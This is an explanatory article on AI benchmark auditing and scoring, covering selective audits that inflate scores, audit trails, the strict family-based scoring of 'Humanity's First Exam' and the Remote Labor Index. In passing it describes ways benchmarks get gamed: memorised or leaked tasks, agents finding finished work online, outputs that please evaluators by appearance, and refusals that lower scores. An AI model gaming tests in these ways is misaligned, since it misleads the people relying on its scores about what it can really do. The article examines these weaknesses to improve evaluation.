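Reviewers who intend to repair a test should check a random sample of the questions that models pass, as well as the ones they fail. If a developer checks only the questions its own model failed, and removes the faulty ones, the model's score will rise. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 questions, and one question in ten is faulty among both its passes and its failures. Removing only the two faulty failures gives 80/98, or 81.6%. Removing all ten faulty questions gives 72/90, which is still 80%. The effect is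 small here, but it grows with the number of faults and always favours the developer. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that its own model o3 had trouble with, but OpenAI used the results to retire the benchmark instead of correcting the scores, so the audit did not raise its score in this way.

### Audit trails

Ganhotra wants this kind of checking to accompany every score, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A published result would come with a record of who reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, and how the benchmark's makers checked for leaks. The record would also include a separate score for any cleaner subset of the tasks.

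The separate score may be the most useful part, because it shows differences that a single overall score hides. Suppose two models score 80% on 500 tasks, but on the 300 tasks that reviewers consider clean, one scores 82% and the other 70%. The second model must have scored 95% on the other 200, which is suspicious if many of those have leaked or contain requirements nobody could guess.

An audit trail exposes problems without fixing them, and readers may ignore it. Anthropic kept reporting its coding scores despite its footnote about memorisation, and Ganhotra notes that OpenAI has done the same. An audit trail can also help people exploit the test. OpenAI published the overall findings of its coding audits but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders could have used those verdicts to check its judgement and calculate cleaner scores, but developers could also have learned exactly which tasks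 accept incomplete work. There is little reason to keep the verdicts secret when a benchmark is about to be retired.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) combines several of these rules with stricter scoring. The Google team wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but should require the same skill. Every model answered each question six times.

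The main score is the chance that a model gets everything right in 16 attempts, four at each question in a family. Suppose it answers three of the questions correctly all six times and misses the fourth once. It has been right in 23 of 24 attempts, or 96%. If testers pick four of its six attempts at the fourth question at random, the chance that they avoid the mistake is

C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 = 1/3,

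where C(*a*,*b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The model therefore gets only 33% for that family.

| Model | Right in a single attempt | Right four times on one question | Right in all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
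| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Average of these five | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |

This scoring makes guessing almost useless, because a model that guesses between two answers has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right 16 times in a row. Memorising one question also helps little with its three variants. In about 8% of wrong answers, models appeared to take a shortcut, either by solving the familiar version of a puzzle and missing a changed detail or by accepting a false premise.

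Most of the fall from 97% to 86% comes from grading questions in families of four. A model that gave the same answers every time and failed 3% of questions would pass about 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of families if its failures were spread evenly. Repeating the same question lowered the average by only 1.4 points, so inconsistent answers explain little of the fall. The stricter score is still useful to someone whose work depends on every step being right, but it doesn't measure inconsistency alone.

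It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Kelly and colleagues gave people only the original questions, which they answered once each and got 90.8% right. If people did equally well on the variants and made mistakes independently, they would get all four questions right only 0.908⁴ ≈ 68% of the time, even if they answered each one only once. The 90.8% is probably slightly too high, because the team discarded every question that fewer than three of its four human testers solved.

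Nobody tested the variants on people, so some may be harder than the originals. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once, but models rarely failed the other three questions. The models may share a weakness, or the variant may be confusing in a way the team's reviewers missed.

The questions are not typical of everyday use either. The team kept a question only if at least one model on a panel of mostly older models got it wrong, a form of adversarial filtering. A model's error rate on the exam therefore doesn't show how often it will fail on ordinary easy requests.

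A model can still succeed with a trick that works every time, such as a rule it has learned for how a family of questions is constructed. The exam also relies on one AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model checked the answers marked wrong and rated only 3% of them as possibly right, but nobody checked the answers marked right in the same way, so any that the judge wrongly accepted would have gone unnoticed. Refusals also lowered some scores. Claude Opus 5.5 would have gained 4.4 points if its refusals had counted as correct, so part of its low score reflects caution rather than an inability to count.

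Kelly and colleagues published 112 of the questions and kept 432 private. The public questions ranked the models almost exactly as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.97, though the team chose them partly because they separated models well. Outsiders can check that fifth of the exam for faults, but they have to trust Google, whose own models compete, with the rest. OpenAI's models took the top two places, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

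### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mantas Mazeika and others, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished project. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

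This design satisfies several of the earlier rules. The tasks are real work, which was true of fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review. The standard is absolute, so an agent gets no credit for merely outperforming other weak agents. There is also no answer key to match and no test file to edit. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5% of the total.

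Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%. With 240 projects, chance typically moves a score near 41% by about three points, so luck can't plausibly explain either the rise or Fable's lead over those two models.

Human evaluators can again be swayed by appearances. They can see whether an animation is smooth, but may not notice an error in a spreadsheet or building plan that looks professional. Developers who train their models to please clients could raise the score without making the work more accurate. An agent with web access might also find the freelancers' finished work, since people often display such projects online. Private projects reduce this risk but don't remove it. The evaluations are also slow and expensive, which makes it harder to repeat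 each project several times, the way Humanity's First Exam repeats its questions.

The choice of projects limits what the score can predict. Mazeika and his colleagues left out projects that require talking with the client, although clients often change their minds or forget to mention something important. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean an agent could take over 41.3% of a freelancer's job.
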